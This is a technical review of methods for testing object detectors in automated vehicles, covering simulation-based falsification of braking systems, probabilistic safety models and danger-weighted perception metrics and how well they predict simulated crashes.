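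The first two steps need no images, so they take little compute. For example, suppose a simplified vehicle brakes at 6 metres per second squared as soon as a sensor detects an obstacle. Its radar works up to 30 metres and its camera up to 60. At 50 km/h it stops in about 16 metres, so the radar is enough and camera errors can't cause a crash. At 80 km/h it needs 41 metres. If it starts between 41 and 60 metres from the obstacle, it stops in time with a perfect camera and crashes with one that detects nothing. If it starts closer than 41 metres, it crashes either way. So only camera errors at high speed and long distance are worth looking for.

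The method can overlook some dangerous errors, because a constant error isn't always the worst kind. A detector that always reports a phantom car doesn't cause a crash, because the vehicle never moves. A perfect detector doesn't cause one either, but a detector that suddenly reports a phantom while the vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h might.

### The emergency-braking study

Dreossi and colleagues applied the method to a simulated emergency braking system approaching a stationary car from up to 60 metres away, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). The system used radar to measure distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, it relied on a camera and an image classifier, a network that predicts whether the picture contains a car. The classifier draws no box, so the choices about overlap and matching don't arise here.

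To find where a network called AlexNet failed to detect cars, the researchers tested it on 1,000 pictures, each described by the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, and interpolated between the results. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. The researchers then simulated the vehicle with pictures from the conditions where AlexNet did poorly. In two cases, they repeated the run with the car moved to one side, where AlexNet recognised it.

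| Starting speed and distance | Picture | Robustness | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | car in the middle, missed | −24.60 | yes |
| 27 mph, 45 m | car in the middle, missed | −23.86 | yes |
| 27 mph, 45 m | car to one side, recognised | 9.09 | no |
| 31 mph, 56 m | car in the middle, missed | −24.38 | yes |
| 31 mph, 56 m | car to one side, recognised | 12.41 | no |
| 28 mph, 50 m | candidate failure | 9.93 | no |
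| 24 mph, 35 m | candidate failure | 7.40 | no |
| 25 mph, 45 m | candidate failure | 7.67 | no |

The paired runs are the most convincing. Speed and distance were the same in both, so the classifier's mistake made the difference between stopping and crashing. (A robustness of −24.60 would literally put the vehicle 24.6 metres past the obstacle. The model presumably doesn't simulate the impact, so the size of a negative value says little about how bad the crash would be.)

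The last three rows show benign failures, which are errors that don't make the vehicle violate its requirement. They would have been hard to predict. The vehicle avoided a collision at 24 mph and 35 metres, when it was 3.3 seconds from the obstacle, but collided at 25 mph and 40 metres, when it was 3.6 seconds away. Dreossi and colleagues don't explain the difference.

They also tested a second network, Inception-v3, on a picture it got wrong with the car 4.88 metres away. The vehicle crashed from any starting speed between 4 and 40 mph, but it did so with a perfect classifier too, because at that distance the system ignores the camera. An error and a crash in the same run therefore don't prove that one caused the other. The tester has to compare the run with one that uses a perfect detector:

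| | No crash with a perfect detector | Crash with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Crash with the real detector** | the error caused the crash (25 mph, 40 m) | the crash would have happened anyway (4.88 m) |
| **No crash with the real detector** | the error was benign (28 mph, 50 m) | the error happened to prevent a crash |

The last combination probably occurs. In the intersection simulations of *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, five cars crossed the vehicle's path. Hiding the first car or adding a phantom version of it raised the odds of a collision sixfold, while doing the same with the third car cut them to about a quarter. The researchers attributed this to the timing of the traffic in their scenario.

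### Searching whole drives

Testing still pictures first is efficient, but the tester must know which pictures correspond to which driving conditions. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) search complete drives instead in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*. Their simulated vehicle used the squeezeDet detector and a simple controller that braked fully when it predicted a collision and also steered away if little time remained. The vehicle drove between parked cars towards a stationary car while a pedestrian crossed the road and turned back.

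Crashes were easy to find with such a simple controller, so the researchers looked for "glancing" cases, where robustness is close to zero and the vehicle either just misses something or hits it very slowly. Developers can use these cases to see where safe behaviour ends, and a small improvement might prevent the low-speed collisions.

The scenario had 13 settings with a few options each, such as the colours and models of the cars, and three continuous settings, such as the pedestrian's speed. Even with the continuous settings reduced to four values each, there were about 31 billion combinations. A covering array of 47 tests included every pair of values. The search then started from the tests with scores closest to zero and varied only the continuous settings, up to a total of 200 simulations. Simulated annealing, which mostly moves towards better scores but sometimes accepts a worse one,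 came closer to zero on average than random sampling.

A detection failure that is harmless in one drive can cause a collision when the settings change. In one drive, squeezeDet failed to detect a white car ahead in some frames, but the vehicle steered around it. The search kept the colours and models the same, changed the continuous settings, and found a drive where failures to detect the same white car led to a rear-end collision.

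The camera was essentially this vehicle's only sensor, so its detection errors were more dangerous than they would be in most automated vehicles. Dreossi and colleagues saw a similar problem in a second study, where a simulated car with only a camera had to brake for cows. Most of the misclassified pictures they tried led to a collision.

A search over whole drives also finds crashes that the detector didn't cause. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined four models that learn detection and planning together. Only 10.6% to 20.7% of their collisions involved undetected objects, while 71% to 85% involved detected ones. However, the study counted objects as detected under the lenient 2-metre rule from nuScenes, so badly placed boxes may still have caused some of the collisions with detected objects.

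Sometimes more than one component contributes to a collision. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a crash in which Apollo never detected a deer, but also a problem to which both perception and planning contributed. A perfect detector would prevent a crash with such joint causes, but a different planner might also prevent it.

### From error rates to the probability of a violation

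Falsification finds individual crashes but doesn't show how likely they are. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a Caltech thesis chapter, calculates that probability from a detector's error rates. In its example, a car approaching a crosswalk must stop just before it if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise.

The calculation starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector reports each class for each true class. At every step, the detector reports a pedestrian, another object or nothing, and the controller has a fixed response to each. The probability of moving from one position and speed to the next is the sum of the probabilities of all reports that lead there. These transition probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Standard software uses the chain to calculate the probability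 that the car meets its requirement.

In the chapter's counts, a lidar detector called PointPillars correctly labelled 1,849 of the 2,907 nuScenes pedestrians within 10 metres, or 64%. Suppose a car has three chances to detect a pedestrian and stops if it succeeds at least once. If the chances are independent, it fails with a probability of 0.36³, or about 5%. But if whatever hides the pedestrian lasts through all three, it fails 36% of the time. The chapter's model treats detection at each step as independent and has no tracker, so it can underestimate the risk from long gaps in detection and overestimate the risk from brief ones. It also covers only one type of sensor and a scene where nothing but the car moves.

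The same method can set a target for the detector. For one controller, the chapter finds that the probability of stopping correctly for a pedestrian is at least 1.58 × TP − 0.622, where TP is the share of pedestrians the detector recognises. The developer wants this probability to be at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk. Solving for TP gives

TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

The detector must therefore recognise about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 unit and 71% at 5 units. These recall thresholds are based on what the vehicle has to do, unlike the 0.75 threshold in the early scene tests.

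Higher recall doesn't always help, because a detector can achieve it by reporting more phantom pedestrians. The car then stops correctly more often but also stops more often for nothing, which violates the half of the requirement that forbids needless stops. The developer still has to decide how many needless stops to accept for each prevented collision.

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, use a simpler formula for motorway driving:

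collision rate = rate of dangerous perception errors × share of time in which such an error would cause a collision

Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars, a research detector, on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three misses that could cause a severe collision. The misses lasted 17 frames in total, or about 12 frames per hour of recording. From data on German motorways, they estimated that a miss would cause a collision during about 20% of driving time, which gives 2.4 severe collisions an hour, or one every 25 minutes. This calculation treats every frame as a new situation, which they acknowledge is a weakness. Counting the misses as three errors instead of 17 gives one severe collision every 2.3 hours. Neither figure describes a real vehicle, since both are based on a single detector and the assumption that every missed car was stationary.

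*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the failure rate of the driving policy (the software that decides how to drive) mostly determines safety. In some experiments, perception failures made the policy 100 to 1,000 times more likely to fail, but they were so rare that this hardly mattered. The two results differ largely because the models are based on different assumptions about the rest of the vehicle. Oboril and colleagues assume that nothing else in the vehicle can make up for a dangerous miss.

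### The argument for counting only system failures

Given how much depends on the rest of the vehicle, a tester might decide to ignore detector errors unless they lead to a system failure. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The purpose of the test is to find out whether the vehicle is safe.
2. Testers can say precisely what a safe vehicle must do, but not what a correct detector must output.
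3. Some detector errors never make the vehicle violate its requirement.
4. An error that never does so doesn't make the vehicle less safe.

The conclusion is that a test should count only errors that lead to a violation.

The second premise comes from *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which argues that the learned component may not need a formal specification if the whole system has one. Dreossi and colleagues designed VerifAI on this basis. The third premise, that "not all misclassifications are made equal", comes from *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018). But neither paper claims that other errors should be ignored. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* accepts that a specification for the component's interface is useful for testing, and adds that it needn't be exact.

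The first premise is too narrow, because developers also test a detector to improve it. The second is true, since any definition of a correct detector involves debatable choices, but so does a requirement for the vehicle, such as whether to forbid only collisions or also near misses. The emergency-braking study supports the third premise well. The fourth is true, but a simulation can show only that an error didn't cause a violation with this planner, these sensors and this timing, not that it never would. The argument fails here unless the tester can rule out a violation with other planners, sensors and timing.

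The same late detection can be harmless with one planner and cause a collision with another. Suppose a vehicle driving at 50 km/h detects a stationary car at 35 metres, later than it should. If its planner takes a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle stops after 30 metres and the late detection is harmless. If a new version of the planner brakes at only 3 metres per second squared for comfort, the vehicle hits the car at 29 km/h, even with the same detector.

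According to *CAMUS* (2019), one reason to verify perception separately is that developers can then reuse it with different planners without proving it correct again. Defenders of the system-level standard can rightly reply that a new planner needs new tests anyway, but a tester who has discarded the benign failures has to search for them again.

*Safe AI* (2022) proposes a compromise in which the planner is used to calculate what the detector must get right. The result is the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition on the detector's output that still keeps the vehicle safe. The detector must report the car by 30 metres with the first planner above, and by 46 metres with the second. If a new planner tolerates everything the old one did, the detector needs no new analysis. (The paper prints this condition the other way round, apparently by mistake.) *Assumption Generation for the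 Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) takes a similar approach to an aircraft that must stay on a taxiway, first analysing the rest of the system to find what it must assume about perception.

**Other sensors.** In the emergency-braking study, radar made every camera error within 30 metres harmless. Defenders of the system-level standard can fairly say that this is the purpose of a second sensor. But if testers excuse camera errors because of the radar, and radar errors because of the camera, they can overlook situations where both fail. Suppose each sensor misses one car in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same car once in 10,000 cases. If heavy spray causes half of each sensor's misses, and always makes both miss the same car, this happens at least once in 200 cases. Testers can find this overlap before it causes a crash only if they record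 each sensor's errors separately.

An error that can cause a crash may look benign by luck. If it causes a crash in one run out of five, depending on small differences in timing, a single run will end safely 80% of the time, and ten runs will all end safely about 11% of the time. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, only about one run in ten ended in a collision at the highest error setting, though some runs at that setting contained no error. Repeating runs reduces this problem, and so does searching for the lowest robustness near each benign failure, as Tuncali and colleagues did with the white car.

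A single missed frame can determine whether a detection failure causes a collision. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* describes a scenario with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker loses the car after nine consecutive missed detections and five more misses lead to a crash. A run with 13 consecutive misses therefore passes a collision test, as does a run with none.

A ten-second drive at 10 frames a second needs 100 images, so a tester who can render 10,000 images can simulate only 100 such drives. Compositional falsification reduces the computation by running full simulations only for promising cases. Scores that estimate danger without driving the vehicle take even less computation. Still-image tests are worth running first because they take less computation than simulated drives, but their failures aren't equivalent to crashes.

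### Which benign failures to record

System failure is still the best standard for deciding whether a particular version of a vehicle is safe enough, but these objections make it a poor one for deciding which detector errors to keep. An error that is harmless now may become dangerous when something other than the detector changes.

The distance results of *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, including the one for linear drift, are weak evidence for recording benign failures. Delaying perception by 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions but reduced the vehicle's average smallest gap to other cars by 0.95 metres. However, errors alone can't explain the study's distance figures. In half of the test settings, the software decided once at the start of each run whether to inject an error, and on average it should have done so in only 18% of runs. Yet the average gap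 across all these runs was 1.73 metres smaller than the baseline of 8.62 metres. If the runs without an error matched the baseline, the gap in the others would have had to shrink by 9.5 metres, more than the whole gap. Something else must have differed between these runs and the baseline runs. The collision results look sounder, because collisions became more frequent as errors became more likely.

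The white car is a better example, since a benign failure there led the search to a crash. A tester can make such failures useful later by recording the robustness of each run and what prevented the violation, such as radar, steering or early braking. If the developer then shortens the radar's range from 30 metres to 20, the tester can repeat the two analyses that take little compute, one with a perfect detector and one with a detector that is always wrong. The tester then needs to run new simulations only for the recorded errors that now fall inside the region of uncertainty.

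## Scores that weigh detection failures by danger

Several research groups have developed scores that use the positions and speeds of the cars to estimate how dangerous a detector error is, without driving the vehicle. A tester can use such a score to decide which errors to simulate first.

Recall can't provide that ranking. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 14 metres per second (50 km/h), and the detector makes three errors in one scene:

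- It misses a car parked at the kerb 60 metres ahead, 3 metres to the right of the vehicle's path.
- It misses a car that is pulling out 12 metres ahead at 4 metres per second. The car's centre is a metre to the right of the vehicle's.
- It finds a car in the next lane, 20 metres ahead and also driving at 14 metres per second, but draws the box 90 centimetres too far to the left.

Seen from above, the last box has an IoU of 0.33. At a threshold of 0.5, all three cars therefore count as missed, and each lowers recall by the same amount. The misplaced box lowers F1 the most, because it counts as a false positive as well as a miss.

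### Safety-critical misses and ghosts

The simplest alternative is to separate dangerous errors from the rest. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) does this and introduces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe driving. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous if two vehicles are closer than a safe distance both lengthwise and sideways. A safety-critical miss is a dangerous situation that the sensing system mistakes for a safe one, and a safety-critical ghost is a safe situation that it mistakes for a dangerous one. False negatives usually cause misses and false positives usually cause ghosts, but a large position error can cause either.

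The safe distance behind another car allows for the worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the vehicle behind accelerates during its reaction time and then brakes only moderately:

safe distance = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the vehicle behind, u the speed of the car in front, ρ the reaction time, a the acceleration during that time, b the moderate braking and B the hard braking. If ρ is 0.3 seconds and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance to the car pulling out is 30 metres. That car is only 12 metres away, so missing it is safety-critical, while the other two errors are not.

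This test is easy to run in a simulator, but it gives only a yes or no. A missed stationary car in the lane becomes safety-critical at 31 metres, and the result is the same whether the car is 30 metres away or 5.

### Weights for each object

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, a paper first presented in 2020, build a graded score on top of RSS:

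score = (MODA + MODP)/2 × collision factor × time factor

MODA is 1 minus the ratio of misses and false positives to real objects. MODP is the average IoU of the matched boxes, and a box that fits badly counts for less if the object is close. To set the collision factor, the method predicts where every object will be over slightly more than the vehicle's braking time. If a missed object comes within the RSS safe distance, the method estimates the speed of a possible impact and the kind of road user involved. The factor is 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it would risk minor injuries, 0.5 if it would risk serious ones and 0 if someone would probably die. The worst missed object sets the factor for the whole frame.

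The time factor is 1 if the detector finds an object within 0.1 seconds of the object becoming safety-critical, and it falls to 0 as the delay reaches the vehicle's braking time. For a vehicle travelling at 14 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, finding a single object after one second gives a factor of 0.6.

Volk and colleagues raised the speeds in one KITTI scene to create a hypothetical collision. The detector found five of the nine objects with no false positives, giving 100% precision and 56% recall, but the safety score was 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist in danger. A score of 0 is a reasonable warning here, but a detector that missed all nine objects would also have scored 0, so a falsification search can't use the score to tell the two cases apart.

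The score can reverse a ranking based on recall. In a simulated motorway scene, the detector RRC found 4% of the objects and scored 0.19, while YOLOv3 found 23% and scored 0.14. Volk and colleagues attribute this to RRC finding more of the objects that mattered for a collision. They may be right, but we can't confirm this from the two totals alone, because the score also includes false positives and the fit of the boxes.

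Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, drop some of these parts because detection time and collision risk largely measure the same thing. Their object score multiplies criticality, which is how urgently the vehicle needs to know about an object, by the severity of a possible collision. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. Criticality depends mainly on the time to collision (TTC), the distance divided by the closing speed:

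criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

The car pulling out is 1.2 seconds from a collision and gets 0.98. An object 4 seconds away gets about 0.01.

For objects that will pass close by without a collision, EPSM applies the same curve to the time until the closest encounter and a similar curve, centred on 4.5 metres, to the distance at that moment. The printed formula takes the higher of the two values, which would give the parked car a score of 0.99 however far away it is now, because the vehicle will pass within 3 metres of it. Taking the lower value gives 0.005, which fits the paper's description much better, so the comparison below uses the lower value.

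EPSM then combines the objects, with the worst one first:

S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

Each c is an object's criticality. For a missed object, w is criticality times severity, and for a detected one it is presumably 0. If severity is 0.5 throughout, missing only the car pulling out gives a score of 0.50, and missing only the parked car gives 0.99. But if the parked car is the only object in the scene, missing it also gives 0.50, because its criticality is in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. EPSM scores from scenes with different traffic are therefore hard to compare, and the weights w are better for ranking single errors.

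Gamerdinger and colleagues give an example in which the detector misses a car coming from the left at an intersection. Over 28 frames, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car approached, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. In 4,995 frames from simulated accidents, average recall was 95% and the average object score was 0.70. The example shows that the object score responds to danger that F1 does not measure. It does not show that the score predicts crashes, because the detections came from a statistical model of a sensor and were not used to drive a vehicle.

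### Braking and steering effort

A weight of 0.98 has no physical meaning. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead ask how hard the vehicle would have to brake or steer because of an error. If it is closing on an object at speed Δv from a distance R, with a reaction time t, the constant braking it needs is

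a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

The term in brackets is the distance that remains after the reaction time. The full version of the formula also allows for the object's acceleration. The score for a missed object, called the maximum deceleration rate, is the hardest braking needed at any point during the miss. Kaul and colleagues call values below 2 metres per second squared safe and values above 6 imminent, and cap the score at 10. With their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car pulling out requires braking of 10²/(2 × 9), or 5.6 metres per second squared.

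For a phantom, the score is the false speed reduction, which is the average braking multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. In one nuScenes recording, a phantom car persisted for 19 seconds about 20 metres ahead of a vehicle driving at about 8 metres per second. Counted frame by frame, this would be 39 false positives. None required braking harder than 1.6 metres per second squared, which a passenger would barely notice. Over the 19 seconds, though, the score reached 7.2 metres per second, enough to bring the vehicle almost to a stop.

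The false speed reduction can exceed the speed a vehicle would actually lose. The highest value in the study is 200 metres per second, or 720 km/h, because the calculation never updates the vehicle's speed as it brakes. It also averages the braking over only the frames that require braking, then multiplies that average by the phantom's whole lifetime. A phantom that lasts ten seconds but requires braking at 2 metres per second squared for only one second scores 20 metres per second instead of 2.

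Even so, duration can change which detector looks worse. On nuScenes, the CenterPoint system produced more phantom cars than a system using the AB3DMOT tracker (40,172 against 36,239), but the AB3DMOT system's phantoms had the higher total danger score (60,242 metres per second against 39,955). The order was reversed on Argoverse 2, so this isn't a fixed property of the two systems.

A third score is the sideways acceleration the vehicle needs to steer clear, which is twice the distance it has to move aside divided by the square of the time available. Two cars 1.8 metres wide need 2.3 metres between their centres to pass with a margin of 50 centimetres. The vehicle must therefore move 1.3 metres to get around the car pulling out. With 0.9 seconds left after the reaction time, this requires 3.2 metres per second squared, which is abrupt but possible.

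The weak part of the method is the filter that decides which objects the vehicle could hit. It checks only whether a collision is physically possible within five seconds, without using lane information. About 90% of the missed cars that the method rated critical on nuScenes weren't in the vehicle's path, and half of those were more than 20 metres to the side. With a stricter filter, the number of missed objects rated critical or worse fell from 2,946 to 47. The choice of filter thus affects the results far more than the braking formula does. In a simulation, the tester can filter objects using the actual lanes and routes.

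### Changes in the vehicle's plan

A planner already takes lanes and routes into account, so another approach is to run it twice on the same scene, with the true objects and then with the detected ones, and compare the plans. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on nuScenes to predict where a vehicle will be over the next four seconds, given the map and the surrounding objects. Its output is a probability for each square of a grid. Their score, planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

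PKL = sum over future moments of KL(P ‖ Q)

P is the distribution of positions given the true objects, and Q is the distribution given the detected ones. KL divergence measures how much Q differs from P, and is 0 if they are the same. Suppose the planner has two options, braking or not braking, and the probability of braking is 90% if the car pulling out is detected and 10% if it is missed. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or 1.76. If missing a parked car changes the probability of braking only from 12% to 10%, the divergence is 0.002.

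PKL scores mostly match common sense about which objects matter, although the network was never given that information. When Philion and colleagues deleted five cars from each scene, PKL was higher if the cars were close or fast, while the nuScenes Detection Score hardly changed. Phantom objects raised PKL most when they were on the vehicle's likely path. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), the MEGVII detector had an average PKL of 0.13 when the vehicle was stationary and 1.35 when it was moving very slowly, although the detector's mean average precision was about the same (0.49 and 0.51).

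Philion and colleagues also showed people pairs of flawed detections on which PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed, and asked which was more dangerous. In 730 responses on 75 scenes, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time. Some of their comments suggest that they misunderstood the task, and agreement with human judgments is weaker evidence than a test in which the vehicle actually drives.

The main problem with comparing plans is that a large change to the plan isn't always a harmful one. In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) contrast a phantom traffic cone that causes a long detour with a real cone detected in slightly the wrong place, which causes a small swerve. The swerve changes the plan less, but the vehicle hits the cone. They propose measuring how an error changes the planner's comparison of its options.

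In their worked example, a vehicle 2 metres wide can drive on or brake hard. Hitting a cone costs 10 points and braking hard costs 5. The cone is really 2 to 3 metres to the left, so driving on is better by 5 points. But the detector places it within a metre of the vehicle's centre line, so braking appears better by 5. Placing the cone 2 to 3 metres to the right would have been a larger error in metres but would have changed neither cost. With this approach, a phantom object can also affect the score by making an option less attractive, even if the final choice stays the same. However, the approach needs a planner that assigns explicit costs, and many learned planners don't.

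Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, avoid running a planner at all. Their planning-aware average precision builds a few facts about planning into the matching rule:

1. Remove objects that other objects hide from the vehicle.
2. Reject a predicted box if its nearest surface is more than 50 centimetres farther away than the real one. This is the margin that they assume the planner keeps.
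3. Match the remaining boxes by corner distance, which is the average distance between the four predicted corners and the four real ones, with limits of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres.

The centre-distance rule in nuScenes accepts a box turned by 90 degrees if its centre is right. With corner distance, such a box for a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide is off by 3.4 metres and fails at every limit. The same rotation error also produces a larger corner distance for a larger object. An error of 30 degrees moves the corners of a 12-metre bus by about 3 metres but those of a bicycle by only about half a metre.

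### The three errors compared

The table gives one score from each group for each of the three errors from the start of the section. The plan column shows how far the error shifts the vehicle's planned position after four seconds, using a simple planner that keeps the vehicle in its lane and at its current speed unless it has to brake for a detected car.

| Error | Recall | EPSM criticality | Braking needed (m/s²) | Change in plan |
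|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car at 60 m, missed | one miss | 0.005 | 1.8 | 0 m |
| Car pulling out at 12 m, missed | one miss | 0.98 | 5.6 | 28 m |
| Car in the next lane, misplaced box | one miss | 0 | 0 | 0 m |

All three scores rank missing the car that pulls out as by far the most serious error, which recall couldn't do. They also rank the misplaced box as the least serious error, or tied for least serious, although F1 ranked it as the most serious. Planning-aware average precision separates the errors less well, because it treats both missed cars as equally bad and counts the misplaced box as correct at three of its four limits.

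The scores differ more if the car pulling out is faster. At 9 metres per second, it requires braking of only 1.2, so the effort score now ranks it below the parked car, which the vehicle would pass without braking. Its EPSM score is still 0.57, and the plan still changes by 8 metres.

### Whether the scores predict driving

The studies by Volk, Gamerdinger, Kaul and their colleagues contain no closed-loop tests, and Kaul and colleagues state that their scores can't replace such tests. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) uses PKL to check detectors selected with danger weights, but PKL is also an offline score.

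The most direct evidence still comes from Schreier and colleagues, who drove with 16 lidar-based detectors in the CARLA simulator. They also ran their planner once on the true objects and once on the detected ones, and measured the distance between the two planned paths. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with the driving score and with the number of collisions.

| Offline score | Driving score | Collisions |
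|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Change in plan, averaged over the path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in plan, at its end | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The planner-based score, which compares plans, did worse than ordinary average precision, even though it used the same planner that drove the vehicle, which should have helped. Schreier and colleagues didn't test PKL itself, which compares probabilities instead of single paths.

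Weighting by danger worked better in a much simpler form. Weighting average precision by the inverse of each object's distance raised its correlation with collisions from 0.903 to 0.955. Its correlation with the driving score fell, because the weighting favours cautious vehicles that complete less of their route. With 16 detectors, the 95% confidence intervals for the two collision correlations are roughly 0.74 to 0.97 and 0.87 to 0.99, so the improvement could be chance. Liao and colleagues likewise predicted collisions best by averaging a safety score with the ordinary nuScenes score.

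Tanaka and colleagues tested their score in closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, a planning benchmark. They started from perfect boxes, moved some of them by 60 centimetres, and let a planner drive using the resulting boxes.

| Error added | Mean average precision | Planning-aware version | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 100 | 0.928 |
| objects within 20 m, too near | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
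| objects within 20 m, too far | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| objects beyond 20 m, too near | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| objects beyond 20 m, too far | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

Ordinary average precision is the same whether the boxes are too near or too far, while the planning-aware version is correctly lower when they are too far. But it gives almost the same score to errors on near and distant objects, although only the near ones did real harm. The score is less closely aligned with driving than Tanaka and colleagues say. In another of their tests, turning the boxes by 7.5 degrees lowered the driving score to 0.854, the worst result so far, yet the planning-aware score was still 91.1. The 60-centimetre shift is also just beyond the 50-centimetre margin, where the score drops most sharply.

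The choice of score can change which detector ranks higher. BEVFusion scores higher than CenterPoint on mean average precision, 68.4 to 56.3, but lower on the planning-aware version, 26.0 to 36.9. Tanaka and colleagues didn't drive with either detector, so we don't know which ranking is right.

Later studies have tested offline scores for planners, which are also used to predict driving from recorded data, though they don't measure detection. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight driving methods on recorded drives and in simulation. A combined score for safety and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with simulated driving. The correlation was 0.83 for the part that measures progress, but only 0.45 for the part that measures collisions, because nearly every method scored close to the maximum on it. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 snapshots of a driving model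 during training and found that snapshots with better collision scores on recorded data tended to drive worse in simulation. The researchers suspect that this is because cars in a recording can't react to the vehicle being tested.

The pattern fits what Schreier and colleagues found. A score based only on danger can predict collisions well but still be a poor measure of overall driving, because a vehicle that barely moves rarely collides with anything.

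### Hand-set weights, other planners and later hazards

The most common complaint about danger scores is that their designers choose the weights by hand. Volk and colleagues got their factors of 0.75 and 0.5 by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into levels. Suppose one detector finds nine of ten objects but misses one that could cause serious injuries, and another finds six of ten but risks only minor injuries. With an average IoU of 0.8, no false positives and no delay, the first scores 0.43 and the second 0.53. If the factor for serious injuries were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the first would score 0.60 and rank above the second. Li and Yang similarly criticize the weights used by Deng and colleagues, which fall with the cube of an object's distance whether the object is in front of the vehicle or behind it.

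Recall also weights detection failures, but it weights them all equally, which is plainly wrong for a parked car at 60 metres and a car pulling out at 12 metres. It is better to vary the weights and check whether the ranking of failures holds. Missing the car pulling out, when that car is slow, ranks first under almost any reasonable weights, so its rank doesn't depend on personal preference. If a pair of failures changes order with every small adjustment, ranking them requires a simulation.

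Planner-based scores have no such weights, but they depend on how the planner tends to drive. In the example, missing the car that pulls out changes the plan by 28 metres if the planner would have braked, but by only 1.3 metres if it would have kept its speed and steered around the car, even though the danger is the same. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* points out that PKL's planner has no information about the intended route, so it may have no basis for choosing between left and right at an intersection. A score from the vehicle's own planner avoids this problem, but the tester has to recalculate it whenever the planner changes.

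The most important objection for scenario-based tests is that a miss can look harmless because it is early. Suppose the parked car at 60 metres is in the vehicle's lane instead of at the kerb. The braking score is still 1.8, which counts as safe. If the detector hasn't found the car 2.9 seconds later, the car is 20 metres away and the score is 6.2, which counts as imminent. The effort scores handle this well when the tester has the whole sequence, because they keep the highest value, but a single still image taken at 60 metres gives only the 1.8.

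PKL has a stricter limit because its grid ends 60 metres ahead. At 108 km/h on a motorway, the vehicle covers that distance in two seconds and needs more than 60 metres to stop, so the score leaves out cars that the vehicle should already be braking for. Planning-aware average precision removes hidden objects, including a car that is about to emerge from behind a van. These choices make sense for comparing detectors in city traffic, but a tester who discards low-scoring errors may lose seemingly benign failures that would cause a crash a few seconds later or with another planner.

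Danger scores are therefore much better for setting priorities than for deciding what counts as a failure. For Schreier and colleagues, calculating the offline scores took about four minutes, while driving one detector through all the routes took three days. A tester can therefore calculate several scores for every error and simulate the errors that rank high on any of them. Simulating a random sample of the low-ranked errors is also useful. If some of those end in collisions, the scores are missing a kind of danger, which the tester can then identify.
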